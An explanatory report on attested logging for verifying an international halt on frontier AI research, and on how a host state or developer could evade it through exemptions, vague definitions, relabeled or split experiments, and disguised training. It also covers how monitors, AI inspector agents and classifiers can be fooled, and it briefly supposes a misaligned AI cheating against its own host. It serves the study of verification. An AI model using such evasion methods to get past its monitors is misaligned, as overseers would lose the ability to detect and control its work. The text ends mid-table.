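# How a state or AI developer could evade attested logging of AI research, and what would catch it

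## What attested logging records and what it leaves out

Attested logging is a proposed way to check whether a government or an AI company is keeping a promise about AI research. Equipment in a data center records what the AI systems there do, and ties each record to cryptographic evidence of the hardware and software that produced it. A rival government can then check the record without trusting the data center's owner. The host party is the state or developer whose facilities are monitored, and the inspecting party is the state or international body that does the checking. No such agreement is in force. So far there are only designs, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that many of the technologies involved still need to be built or stress-tested.

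### Why restrict research, and why log it

Such an agreement is meant to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, before people know how to control it. A state that holds back alone may let its rivals take the lead, so Baker and colleagues think states might cooperate only if they can verify each other's compliance.

AI progress comes from computing power, data and algorithms together. Computing power is the obvious one to control because only it has much of a physical footprint, in chips and the data centers that house them. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI would keep improving under a halt that covered only chips, because researchers would go on finding better algorithms and data, and the permitted chips would do more each year. Scher adds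 that some research would make a halt harder to verify. For example, methods for training a model across many scattered sites would make large training runs harder to find.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) describes a possible halt in enough detail to test a logging scheme against it. The draft agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and require monitoring for runs above 10^22. Owners would have to register any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster of about that size would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and roughly two years to perform 10^24. For comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art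 in August 2025.

Older models are hard to restrict under the draft. By mid-2025 there were already between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 line, and the developers of many had published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with enough chips run it. The draft does not prohibit people from using those models, but it caps further training of them at 10^23 operations.

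All of these limits are quantities. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what a system can do, but they chose to limit operations because operations are easier to define and measure. The draft also restricts research, and whether an experiment counts as restricted research, meaning research that the agreement prohibits, depends on what the experiment is about. A power meter can help check the limits on quantities, but checking the research restrictions requires records that include some of the experiment's content.

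Until recently, getting such records would have meant monitoring people. Scher estimates that plausibly thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI. Tracking that many people is feasible, but it raises legal and moral objections. Closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer objections. An AI agent doing research also leaves better evidence than a person, because its prompts, the code it writes and the experiments it launches all pass through data center hardware in a form that a machine can copy, while much of a human researcher's work happens in their head.

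Research work is already shifting from people to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of research tasks its coding agents finish with no human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026 for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) repeats these figures and reports that the rates varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day at list prices. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise is not a clean measure of the agents' ability.

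METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying the same question, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's models now get better at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they used to, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. The twofold estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis and dropping to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other companies.

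Judging by these numbers, a log of AI activity at a leading developer would probably already capture a large part of the research, though much of it still happens between people. The share the log would capture is growing fast. But automation also helps a cheater, because software is easy to copy and much harder to find than a team of experts. Scher points out that a secret project that once needed both rare experts and computing power may soon need only the computing power.

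METR's visit also showed why nobody proposes handing the logs over. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. A rival government would get less than METR, which Anthropic had invited in, so any workable log has to let people verify it without reading it.

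### One request, from tap to audit

The most concrete public design is *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft posted online to attract criticism. It plans for the worst case, in which the host government colludes with all its companies to cheat and the inspecting government wants to steal the host's models. The goal is equipment that engineers can add to existing data centers in weeks or months, at under 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally under 1%.

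Suppose a researcher's agent asks a model to write the code for an experiment. The request travels to a pod, a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips inside a guarded perimeter. The only way in or out is a link with a network tap, a device that copies or fingerprints passing data. The tap is deliberately simple. It can't identify the request or detect where it begins and ends, because it receives only a stream of bytes in which the agent's prompt and the model's answer are mixed with file transfers and other users' traffic.

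The tap cuts the stream into chunks and computes a hash of each one. A hash is a short string that changes if even one bit of the chunk changes, and nobody can reconstruct the chunk from it. The tap sends the signed hashes out of the building over an optical fiber, while the traffic itself stays inside. A splitter in the fiber gives both parties the same signal, so the host party can recompute every hash from its own copy of the traffic and check that the tap is sending out nothing else.

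The inspecting party now has a very long list of hashes, which are meaningless on their own but prevent the host party from later changing its account of the underlying data. The host must keep that data, or be able to reproduce it exactly, and it writes a manifest stating what each stretch of hashes represents, such as a model's answer to a prompt or a file download.

Some time later, the inspecting party picks hashes at random and challenges the host party to account for them. The host party brings the matching data into an auditing environment, a small group of machines inside its own facility with no connection to the outside world. The group includes at least three sets of machines, built from different supply chains. The host party trusts one set, the inspecting party trusts another, and a third party trusts another. Each set checks that the data produce the committed hashes and that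 the manifest describes the data correctly.

The next step is re-execution, which means running the sampled computation again to see whether it gives the recorded result. Small differences in the order of additions change the last digits of a model's arithmetic, so the host party has to record for the auditors the exact weights, the type of chip, the software versions, how the chips shared the work, and how many requests the pod was processing at once. The fast machines that redo the heavy computation never receive the answer the host party claimed, so a corrupted machine cannot simply repeat it. Finally, screening software checks whether the reconstructed job was training or ordinary use of a finished model (inference), whether the model is on an approved list, and whether the content suggests a forbidden purpose. The separate sets of machines must produce the same verdict before any result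 leaves the room, and if they find no problem, the result contains little more than the hashes that were checked.

The audit can fail in three ways, each with different implications. If the host party cannot produce the data, or the data do not match the hash, it fails the audit. If the data match but the re-run gives a different output, the host party may have lied about the job, or it may have a bug. If the auditing machines disagree with each other, they release no output and an investigation starts.

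Readers of the draft challenged re-execution most. One argued that exact repeatability depends on the entire software stack, much of it closed, and that requiring it everywhere would slow honest and dishonest work alike and drive both onto unmonitored machines. The reply, which the critic accepted, was that inference is already mostly repeatable, including in DeepSeek's recent code. But each training step depends on the ones before it, so in the critic's view a sample of training can't be re-checked without a lot of computation. The fallback proposed in the thread is to verify inference first and audit finished models until methods for verifying training mature. Much restricted research would consist of training experiments, so this is a real gap for now.

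### What a clean audit proves

A passed audit is strong evidence only that a particular model, given a particular input, produced a particular output at about the recorded time, on hardware behind a particular tap. Even this assumes that the equipment is trustworthy, since a compromised chip or tap could undermine every later step.

Re-execution can confirm that a model wrote a certain piece of code, but not whether the code is meant to make a permitted product cheaper or a prohibited model better. A person or a classifier has to judge that, and the design assigns the job to "inspector agents", AI systems that read the reconstructed record and return a verdict. Even well-informed people with good access can differ over this kind of judgment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its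 July models was low, yet found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research.

A clean audit also cannot establish that nothing happened elsewhere. Baker and colleagues divide verification into showing that declared uses of computing power, meaning those reported to the inspecting party, are compliant and showing that there are no undeclared ones. The second requires accounting for all the activity in known data centers and ruling out hidden ones. A tap helps with the known data centers. When a reader objected that the whole scheme fails if a state can build data centers without the inspecting party's knowledge, the reply was yes, with the remark that the problem is important, upstream and more political than technical.

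How much these limits matter depends on who is cheating, and Scher considers three kinds of violator. The most dangerous is a state running something like a secret Manhattan Project, with good security and possibly its own hidden data centers. Inspectors may not know the project exists. The second kind is established developers such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which are very good at AI, well known to inspectors and generally law-abiding. The third is rogue academics and other people with few resources. They might continue out of conviction, and Scher expects them to progress slowly, or through some new paradigm, if at all.

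Logging works best on established developers, because their chips are in known places and their lawyers would like them to comply. Scher's guess, which he calls speculative, is that making the research a crime would by itself cut total effort on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its former level. Logging constrains the covert state project mostly indirectly. The project can try out ideas on a few hidden chips, but the largest clusters are likely to be declared ones, and if it scales an idea up there, the new method has to appear in a training run that inspectors can review.

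### Deterrence by sampling

No inspecting party could re-run everything. The working draft takes as its reference a fleet of 200,000 AI chips answering about 17 billion requests a day. Its answer is to stop trying to make cheating impossible and make it a bad bet. The idea comes from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, who described the "covert adversary", a party willing to cheat only so long as nobody finds out. Such a party is deterred when

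p × C > G

where p is the chance of detection, C the cost of getting caught and G the expected gain from cheating. An attacker who doesn't mind exposure can try again and again until something works. A covert one loses the first time it slips, which turns the usual advantage of attackers over defenders around.

Engineers control only one of the three numbers in the inequality: p, the chance of detection. If p is 0.95, the penalty needs to be slightly larger than the prize, but if p is 0.05, it has to be 20 times as large. A government that believed a secret lead in AI would permanently settle its rivalry might put G so high that no penalty available to other states would be enough. C is also much smaller if the violation is discovered after the cheater has what it wanted. One commenter raised the case in which the cheater is the AI system itself, working against a host party that intends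 to comply. The consequences of getting caught may not deter a misaligned model, and then the argument doesn't apply to it.

For p there is a simple formula. If a fraction f of the records is false and the inspecting party draws n of them at random, the chance of drawing at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of the records is false, each random draw misses the false ones with probability 1 − f, and all n draws miss with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore 1 − (1 − f)^n, which is about 95% when 1% of records are false and 300 are drawn. This chance doesn't depend on the total number of records, so the scheme is practical at large scale: 300 draws work as well on 17 billion records as on a million.

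Even 1% of the work can be a lot of computing. On a fleet of 200,000 chips, it is what 2,000 chips do, assuming that requests are all about the same size. The draft agreement covers clusters of 16 chips. If each chip counts as one H100, that is 0.008% of the fleet, and having a 95% chance of catching a falsehood that small takes about 37,000 draws, or four months at 300 a day. Whether that is soon enough depends on how much damage 16 chips can do in the meantime. The working draft leaves readers to decide what scale of evasion would matter.

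This arithmetic assumes that auditors recognize a false record when they draw one. They will recognize a missing file or a mismatched hash, but they may miss prohibited research disguised as permitted work. If the screening software spots only one in ten of the false records it checks, the effective f in the example falls from 1% to 0.1%, and 300 draws have a 26% chance of catching at least one. Drawing more records raises that chance only if the software can spot some of the false ones.

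False alarms also make cheating harder to catch. Suppose one honest record in 10,000 fails its check because of a hardware glitch or a software fault. The 37,000 draws needed to find those 16 chips would then produce about four innocent failures alongside an expected three real ones, and the host party could dismiss all seven as malfunctions. One critic of the design thought a clever cheater would aim for this, keeping real failures rare enough to pass for false alarms while the inspecting party got used to dismissing anomalies. The design calls for testing to learn the typical false positives, and for a procedure, agreed beforehand, for escalating an anomaly until the parties determine whether it was error or malice. Nobody has written that procedure. Until someone does, the critic's point stands, because the false alarm rate depends on the detector and negotiation can't lower it.

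### Three ways past the log

The ways a host party can evade the audit differ mainly in how they affect the record. Some work is exempt under the rules. A government may have exempted its military facilities, or the definition of restricted research may narrowly exclude what a developer wants to do. An inspector who checked every record would find nothing false, because the host party has broken no rule.

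Other work appears in the log under a false description. The host party may present a prohibited experiment as a permitted one, or may have tampered with the equipment that makes the records. Random sampling was designed to catch these false records, and whether it does depends on how many there are and how reliably auditors recognize the ones they examine.

The rest of the work never enters the log. It runs on hidden chips, on copied weights in a building with no taps, or on a contractor's machines abroad, or it stays in the notebooks and small computers of unmonitored people. The declared records can then all be true. If they are, f in the formula is zero, and checking records has no chance of detecting the work, whether the inspecting party draws 300 of them or all 17 billion.

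## National-security exemptions and gaps in definitions

A host party doesn't have to hide work that the agreement exempts or that falls just outside its definition of restricted research. If the inspecting party objects, the host party can cite the agreement's text. Honest governments also want exemptions and loose wording, so asking for them is only weak evidence of a plan to cheat.

### What the EU AI Act leaves out

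The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, shows what governments leave out when they write binding rules for AI, though it isn't an arms control agreement. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains that the Act doesn't apply to research, development and prototyping before a system or model reaches the market. It also doesn't apply to systems intended only for military, defense or national-security purposes.

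The Act's military exclusion depends on what a system is used for. It applies "regardless of the type of entity" doing the work, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 2*, so a private company working for a defense ministry can qualify. According to an explanatory passage on the site of DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, a system sold for civilian purposes falls outside the Act when someone uses it for military purposes, even without modifying it. A critique on the legal site Verfassungsblog predicts legal uncertainty at the boundary because national security is hard to distinguish from public security.

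Lawmakers based the exclusion on the EU's founding treaty, which leaves national security to the member states (their explanation is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 24*). They left the exclusion unchanged when they amended the Act in July 2026, judging by the list of changes in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

These exclusions suit a law about products, but in an agreement about research they would exempt most of what the agreement is meant to cover. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes models that developers use for research before release. If a research agreement borrowed that clause, a developer could build a much stronger model, use it only for more AI research, and argue that the rules never applied. The Act's exemption for science is narrower.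 The official text from the Council of the European Union exempts systems whose sole purpose is scientific research, so a general coding agent isn't exempt just because a researcher uses it.

### Submarine fuel and germ defense

Arms control offers a closer parallel. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make any, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for their nuclear material. Paragraph 14 of the standard accounting agreement, INFCIRC/153, lets a state take material out of the accounting for a military use other than explosives, once it has made an arrangement with the agency. The treaty never banned such uses, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2023). Negotiators had submarine engines in mind, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Naval Nuclear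 Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (2017).

Some submarine reactors run on uranium that would also work in a bomb. *The Nonproliferation and Disarmament Challenges of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* describes a loophole in which a state legally withdraws uranium for its navy and then diverts some of it into weapons. The inspectors' books would show an ordinary withdrawal.

The exemption, written around 1970, stayed hypothetical until 2021, when Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AUKUS, a partnership that relies on it to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. The IAEA circulated to its members two papers from the same series that object to the deal. One puts the fuel at 4 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for 160 bombs at 25 kilograms each. The other gives a lower figure of about two tonnes or more, and its main objection is to the precedent, since the agency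 has no experience of suspending safeguards in this way. According to an opinion article in InDepthNews, nobody has ever defined which military uses qualify for the exemption.

*The Nonproliferation and Disarmament Challenges of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* proposes keeping highly enriched uranium out of future warships of states without nuclear weapons, clarifying the points at which safeguards stop and resume, and adding checks that limit the amounts involved. An AI agreement could apply similar accounting to chips, which inspectors can count as they enter and leave an exempt site. This accounting would work much less well for what the site produces, because a better training method can't be weighed like uranium and a researcher can leave with it memorized.

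The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has a looser exemption. It bans germs and toxins in types and quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Vaccine makers need dangerous germs, and defensive researchers may want to study how a weapon would work, so an experiment's legality can depend on its purpose. In 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. US officials called the project defensive, but some arms control specialists thought it broke the treaty. The convention has no inspectors to settle such disputes, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons program while it was a member.

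A similar argument could arise over AI. Some commenters on the proposed halt worried that governments would lose track of what a covert project could achieve. One possible answer is a closely supervised "shadow" project that tries to match what a covert one could do. This would be restricted research for a protective purpose, and if an international body may do it, a state might ask for the same right.

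### Why states might insist on an exemption

A state may refuse any agreement that opens its military computers to a rival. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, see this as the central political problem with some AI agreements, because the openness that proves compliance can also make a state less secure. They think states could verify rules for data centers after about five years of serious effort, but that rules for AI-enabled weapons would still be hard to verify. Some objections would be unrelated to AI, because a military data center doing other work can still exceed the draft agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. A halt needs both the United States and China, so the armed forces of either country might be able to block it.

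Exemptions can also help the inspecting party. If a state declares an exempt site, inspectors know where it is and can watch its buildings and power supply by satellite. Without an exemption, the state might build a secret site for its military AI.

Exempting activities that are hard to verify also has a precedent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 allowed underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground for decades, but the treaty did end their tests in the atmosphere.

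A full exemption for military AI would probably be worse. It would take 16 H100s two years to reach the prohibited 10^24 operations, but an exempt site with 10,000 could do it in a little over a day, so a single site of that size would make the limit on training meaningless for the state that owned it. Exempting a military site from visits by foreign inspectors may be tolerable, but exempting it from the limits isn't, unless the site is very small.

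### Why restricted research is hard to define

The draft would restrict research that "materially" advances toward superintelligence or undermines verification. Its list includes better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. A training method is covered only if it would "significantly" raise capability or "dramatically" reduce the computing needed, and the draft doesn't quantify either term. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute team behind the draft has acknowledged that it doesn't yet have a good, specific definition. Scher's later paper on verifying the restrictions sets the question aside.

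Efficiency is probably the hardest case. A company serving a permitted model to millions of people has a legitimate reason to make it cheaper to run, but many of the techniques for doing so also let a developer get more capability from the same chips. Twenty-two successive savings of 5% reduce the cost by about two-thirds, yet if the agreement judges each improvement separately, none may be large enough to count.

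Safety research has the same problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, grew partly out of safety research and then helped make chatbots commercially useful. The draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations, but Scher expects serious tests of a model's research ability to involve fine-tuning (further training) to bring that ability out. The testers may learn from that work how to make the model more capable.

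Better training data can also raise capability without any new algorithm. Scher thinks such improvements may be hard to define and suggests measurable rules for inspectors to check instead, such as a limit on the share of AI-generated text or on the subjects the data cover. One of his examples would cap computer code at 5% of a model's training data. A developer can tell whether it is obeying such a cap, but 5% of a huge dataset is still a lot of code, and the cap doesn't restrict the code's quality.

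Chip design is easier to police because inspectors can measure the resulting chip's performance, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. But no sharp line separates AI chips from other chips, so an improved graphics chip for games might also be better for training AI.

The draft's wording leaves another gap. Its list covers methods for *training* general-purpose systems, but the commentary says the ban should also cover algorithms for running them. Elsewhere, the definition of methods for creating frontier models excludes anything that doesn't change the model's parameters, such as prompting. Yet much of what an AI agent can do depends on its instructions, its tools and how several copies divide a task. The general ban on work that "materially" advances toward superintelligence might cover improvements to these, but a developer could plausibly argue that it doesn't.

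The draft also permits research on specific applications, including scientific discovery, provided that it doesn't advance general capabilities. AI research is itself a science, so a tool that plans and runs experiments could fall inside or outside this exemption. A developer who lies about the tool's purpose is mislabeling covered work, but one who describes it truthfully could still argue that it is legal.

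### How a fixed threshold loses force

Limits on computing avoid these arguments about purpose, but they get weaker as algorithms improve. The draft cites a 2024 estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold each year. If a model needs C operations today, matching it after t years takes

C / 3^t

The table applies this to the draft's prohibited level of 10^24 operations.

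| Years of progress | Operations needed to match today's 10^24 model | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days |

After a little over four years, the compute needed to match a model that the draft originally prohibited falls below 10^22 operations, the level at which monitoring begins. Someone with 16 H100s could then train an equivalent model without registering the chips or reporting the run.

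The real pace could be faster, because the estimate predates the shift of research work to AI agents. If the number of operations needed fell ninefold a year, the same erosion would take about two years. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed about sevenfold by itself.

Existing laws also use fixed thresholds. According to Kodama and Chen, the EU's safety requirements apply from 10^25 operations and California's from 10^26. If the computation needed to build an equally capable model falls threefold each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations when a law passes will need only 10^25 about two years later. A new developer could then build that model without coming under the California law, unless legislators had lowered the threshold.

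Negotiators can close some gaps in how operations are counted. For example, a developer might argue that operations on shorter, less precise numbers count for less. The draft addresses this by counting either the raw total or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. A final text should also specify whether several training runs on the same model count together.

The restrictions on research are meant partly to keep new methods from weakening the limits on training, so those limits depend on the vaguest part of the agreement. Any method that falls outside the definition of restricted research, or leaks from an exempt laboratory, makes the training thresholds less effective against everyone who learns it.

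### Narrowing the gaps

The main alternative to fully exempting military sites is managed access, which lets inspectors check compliance while the host party protects its secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for it in challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of suspected sites. The host party may cover sensitive equipment and log off computers, but it must then make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern another way. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well managed access would work in one with a reluctant host. Under the draft agreement, sensitive data centers would similarly get more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, but the limits on training would still apply. The draft notes that other parties might find this special treatment unfair.

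Declarations are less demanding for the host party. A state could report the location, chip count and rough purpose of each exempt site, and the inspecting party could compare the report with satellite images and chip sales. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention already have a procedure for declaring their biological defense programs each year, although no inspectors check the declarations. For AI, a declaration would help expose an exempt site that kept growing, but it would be weak evidence of what the chips were used for.

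Under the draft, any training run above 10^22 operations could use only methods on an approved list, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the code before the run began. A run could be stopped for using an unlisted method without anyone proving the method dangerous, so the burden of proof would fall on the developer. This would catch a method from an exempt laboratory if someone tried to scale it up on declared chips. It wouldn't catch the method in smaller runs, or inside an exempt site large enough to do its own training. The list would also block harmless methods until the technical body approved them.

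Scher also suggests that high-risk organizations register their research plans in advance. They could then no longer claim an honest misunderstanding, because restricted research would go ahead only if reviewers had misclassified it or the organization had bypassed them. But reviewers would have to predict where a project will lead, which is difficult even for the people doing it. Another check is to test models for gains that their declared computing and methods don't explain. Scher treats a surprising result only as a reason to investigate, because researchers can't yet predict capabilities well from the inputs.

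Regular review can keep thresholds up to date, but only for a while. To offset a threefold annual improvement, the limit on unregistered clusters would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. Eventually the limit would cover ordinary home computers, which the draft's designers doubt anyone could monitor and don't think anyone should.

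All of these remedies need someone to decide unclear cases. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is one model. It made information about nuclear weapons secret by default and let a commission release whatever it judged harmless, so information that the wording didn't clearly cover tended to stay secret. The draft gives a comparable job to its technical body, whose research division would interpret the definition and answer researchers' questions. If delay would be dangerous, the head of the technical body could immediately change which research is restricted, for 30 days.

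A state accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Unresolved complaints would go to an executive council, which would at first consist of the United States and China and would need consensus for any new decision. If that rule covers findings of violation, the council couldn't rule against either country without that country's own vote. The council would also have to approve any change to the definition that lasted beyond 30 days, so either country could keep a useful gap open by voting no.

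## Prohibited research disguised as permitted work

A host party without an exemption can still do restricted research on logged chips by lying about its purpose. The log is complete, the hashes match, and the recorded computations took place; only their stated purpose is false.

The two main ways to disguise prohibited research are relabeling and splitting. Relabeling means giving a prohibited experiment a permitted description. For example, a company might record a test of a new training method as quality testing for a product, or as part of a biology project. Splitting means dividing a prohibited project into jobs that each look ordinary. The job descriptions may be true, because each job does clean a dataset or compare two settings on a small model. A reviewer may detect relabeling by examining a single job closely enough, but can detect splitting only by looking at many jobs together.

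*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats using an approved model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to catch, and reasons that a system able to catch it could also catch secret training. Re-execution doesn't help much, because it only checks that outputs were produced as claimed. Baker and colleagues treat checking that models, data and code have the properties the rules require as a separate task.

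### What power and memory use reveal

The least intrusive checks don't read any content. Training a model on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, because the chips also work backward through the model to calculate how to adjust its weights. That extra work affects how the chips use power and memory.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine built-in counters once a second on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their 1,404 test runs included AI training and inference, scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining, and their software distinguished training from the other workloads with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they then devised ways to disguise training and retrained the software to recognize them. The software caught disguised training spread over several chips at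 least 99.6% of the time. It did worst against single-chip disguises designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the software, catching 43% to 87% of those it had not seen before.

An inspecting party might prefer to use its own instrument rather than rely on counters built into the host party's chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising training and caught three of them at least 99% of the time. The fourth evaded detection fairly often until they added a rule aimed at it, which raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

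Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated metering the power supply of a whole facility. They caught at least 96% of undisguised training with a 1% false-alarm rate. One of their eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a full day they still caught at least 87% of the runs that used it. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with this disguise took two to four times as much computing.

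In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart expected that classifying work by its power use would be difficult if a state was trying to hide the work. The newer results are more encouraging, but none of the three teams tested a full-size data center whose owner was trying to cheat.

All of these methods test whether chips are training a model, which matters only if the rules forbid training on those chips. The draft agreement allows small training runs, and a run that tests a forbidden method may use power in much the same way as one that uses an approved method. An AI agent that plans experiments and writes the code for them is doing inference, just like an agent that answers customers' questions. Scher likewise thinks most realistic definitions of restricted research would be hard to enforce by classifying chip activity.

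Physical measurements can still expose a crude lie, such as training recorded as inference. They also support what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, in which a data center registers what its chips did and shows that too few unregistered chip-hours remain for a violation. This method misses a relabeled experiment because its chip-hours are registered as permitted work.

### Reading prompts, code and plans

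Judging the purpose of a job requires reading its content. Scher suggests running classifiers on all inference, including users' prompts and the models' answers and tool use. AI companies already screen for other prohibited uses, so he expects adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Proving to a foreign inspector that the screening covers everything would be much harder.

Early versions of the inspection software exist. According to the working draft, Hausenloy and Li built an inspector from Anthropic's Claude model that reads measurements from chips and returns a verdict, its confidence and the evidence it used. Their demonstration distinguished training from inference and estimated model size, which is easier than judging purpose. In another design, Agentic Witnessing, an AI auditor reads private files but may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so it reveals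 very little about them. The draft lists making such inspectors robust to deliberate deception as an open problem, and Scher has the same worry about classifiers.

Because the data underlying the log have to stay available, inspectors can screen old records again with better software. A cheater therefore has to fool future classifiers as well as today's, without knowing what they will detect. AI is improving quickly, so this should deter anyone planning a long deception. It is less of a deterrent if the host party expects to finish its project within a few months, or if the agreement lets it delete records after a short time.

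Code is harder to mislabel than a prompt, because a program that tests a new way of updating a model's weights has to contain the new update rule, whatever the project is called. Scher proposes that an AI system screen all the code at organizations likely to do restricted research, perhaps along with their experiment logs and research documents. The system would tell inspectors only what it found, such as a new training algorithm, and would never show them the code.

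He thinks it would be hard to assure inspectors that the right review happens every time, and to ensure that the reviewing AI is competent, hard to trick and not working against the verification itself. Attested logging should help with the first problem, because re-execution requires the exact software that a job used, so auditors can compare it with the version that passed review. But efficiency research is hard to classify through code review, as it is under the legal definition, because the code doesn't show whether its owner wanted a cheaper product or a more capable model.

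Inspectors could compare computing jobs with a research plan registered in advance. Suppose a company registers a project to test whether its chatbot gives safe medical advice, but the project uses most of its computing to train small models from scratch. Software could detect that mismatch without understanding the research. The United States already requires advance review of clinical trials and of research on human subjects. Those reviews are slow, though Scher thinks an automated version could be much faster. The comparison would still produce many false alarms, because honest researchers often change direction. A vague enough plan would also fit almost any experiment, including a prohibited one.

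Inspectors would have less to judge if the models couldn't do restricted research, or refused to. Scher suggests a list of approved models that developers have limited in this way, but notes that all current methods of limiting them have serious weaknesses. Scher and Thiergart thought developers could probably train the models of 2024 to refuse to violate international agreements, given a few years of work, but expected this to become much harder with more capable systems.

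### Why splitting defeats job-by-job review

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes messages that are harmful on their own from messages that are harmful only together with others. A monitor can catch the first kind without context. For the second kind, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that judging each request alone can't stop a task split across several requests, but reliably linking those requests to one party can. A better classifier for single jobs wouldn't stop a split task either, because other people run the same jobs for permitted reasons.

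*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) warned that developers might split a large project into smaller ones that each fall below a reporting threshold, and suggested that cloud companies share information to detect this. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) compared the tactic to "structuring", in which money launderers split a large payment so that no part triggers a report.

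Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude as training material for their own models. A typical prompt, which asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, looked harmless by itself. The pattern appeared only across accounts, when hundreds of them sent tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic connected the accounts through shared payment methods, synchronized timing and technical details of the requests, and it found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

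The case shows that linking works at scale, but Anthropic had an easier job than a treaty inspector would because it was examining outsiders on its own system. Under an agreement, the suspect may be the company that issues the accounts and names the projects, so inspectors couldn't accept those labels without checking them.

Adding up the computing used may be enough to catch large training runs disguised as permitted work. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose that cloud companies first flag any job that could be training, based on its total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines. The companies would then add together each customer's flagged jobs if they ran one after another, or side by side while exchanging a lot of data. If the total passed the legal limit, an inspector would investigate. For a limit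 of 10^26 operations, they suggest flagging jobs starting at 10^24. The method is hard to fool because developers can disguise a job by adding activity, but they can't remove the computing that training needs. Seferis and Fist note that it could fail if developers learn to train large models in parallel pieces that exchange almost no data.

Adding up jobs is less useful for catching research that has been split into small experiments, because a hundred of them may together stay far below any limit and still produce a prohibited method. Reviewers need other evidence that the experiments are part of one project, and all of it can have an innocent explanation.

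| Link between jobs | What might raise suspicion | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared code | An unusual routine appears in projects that supposedly have nothing in common | Programmers reuse code constantly |
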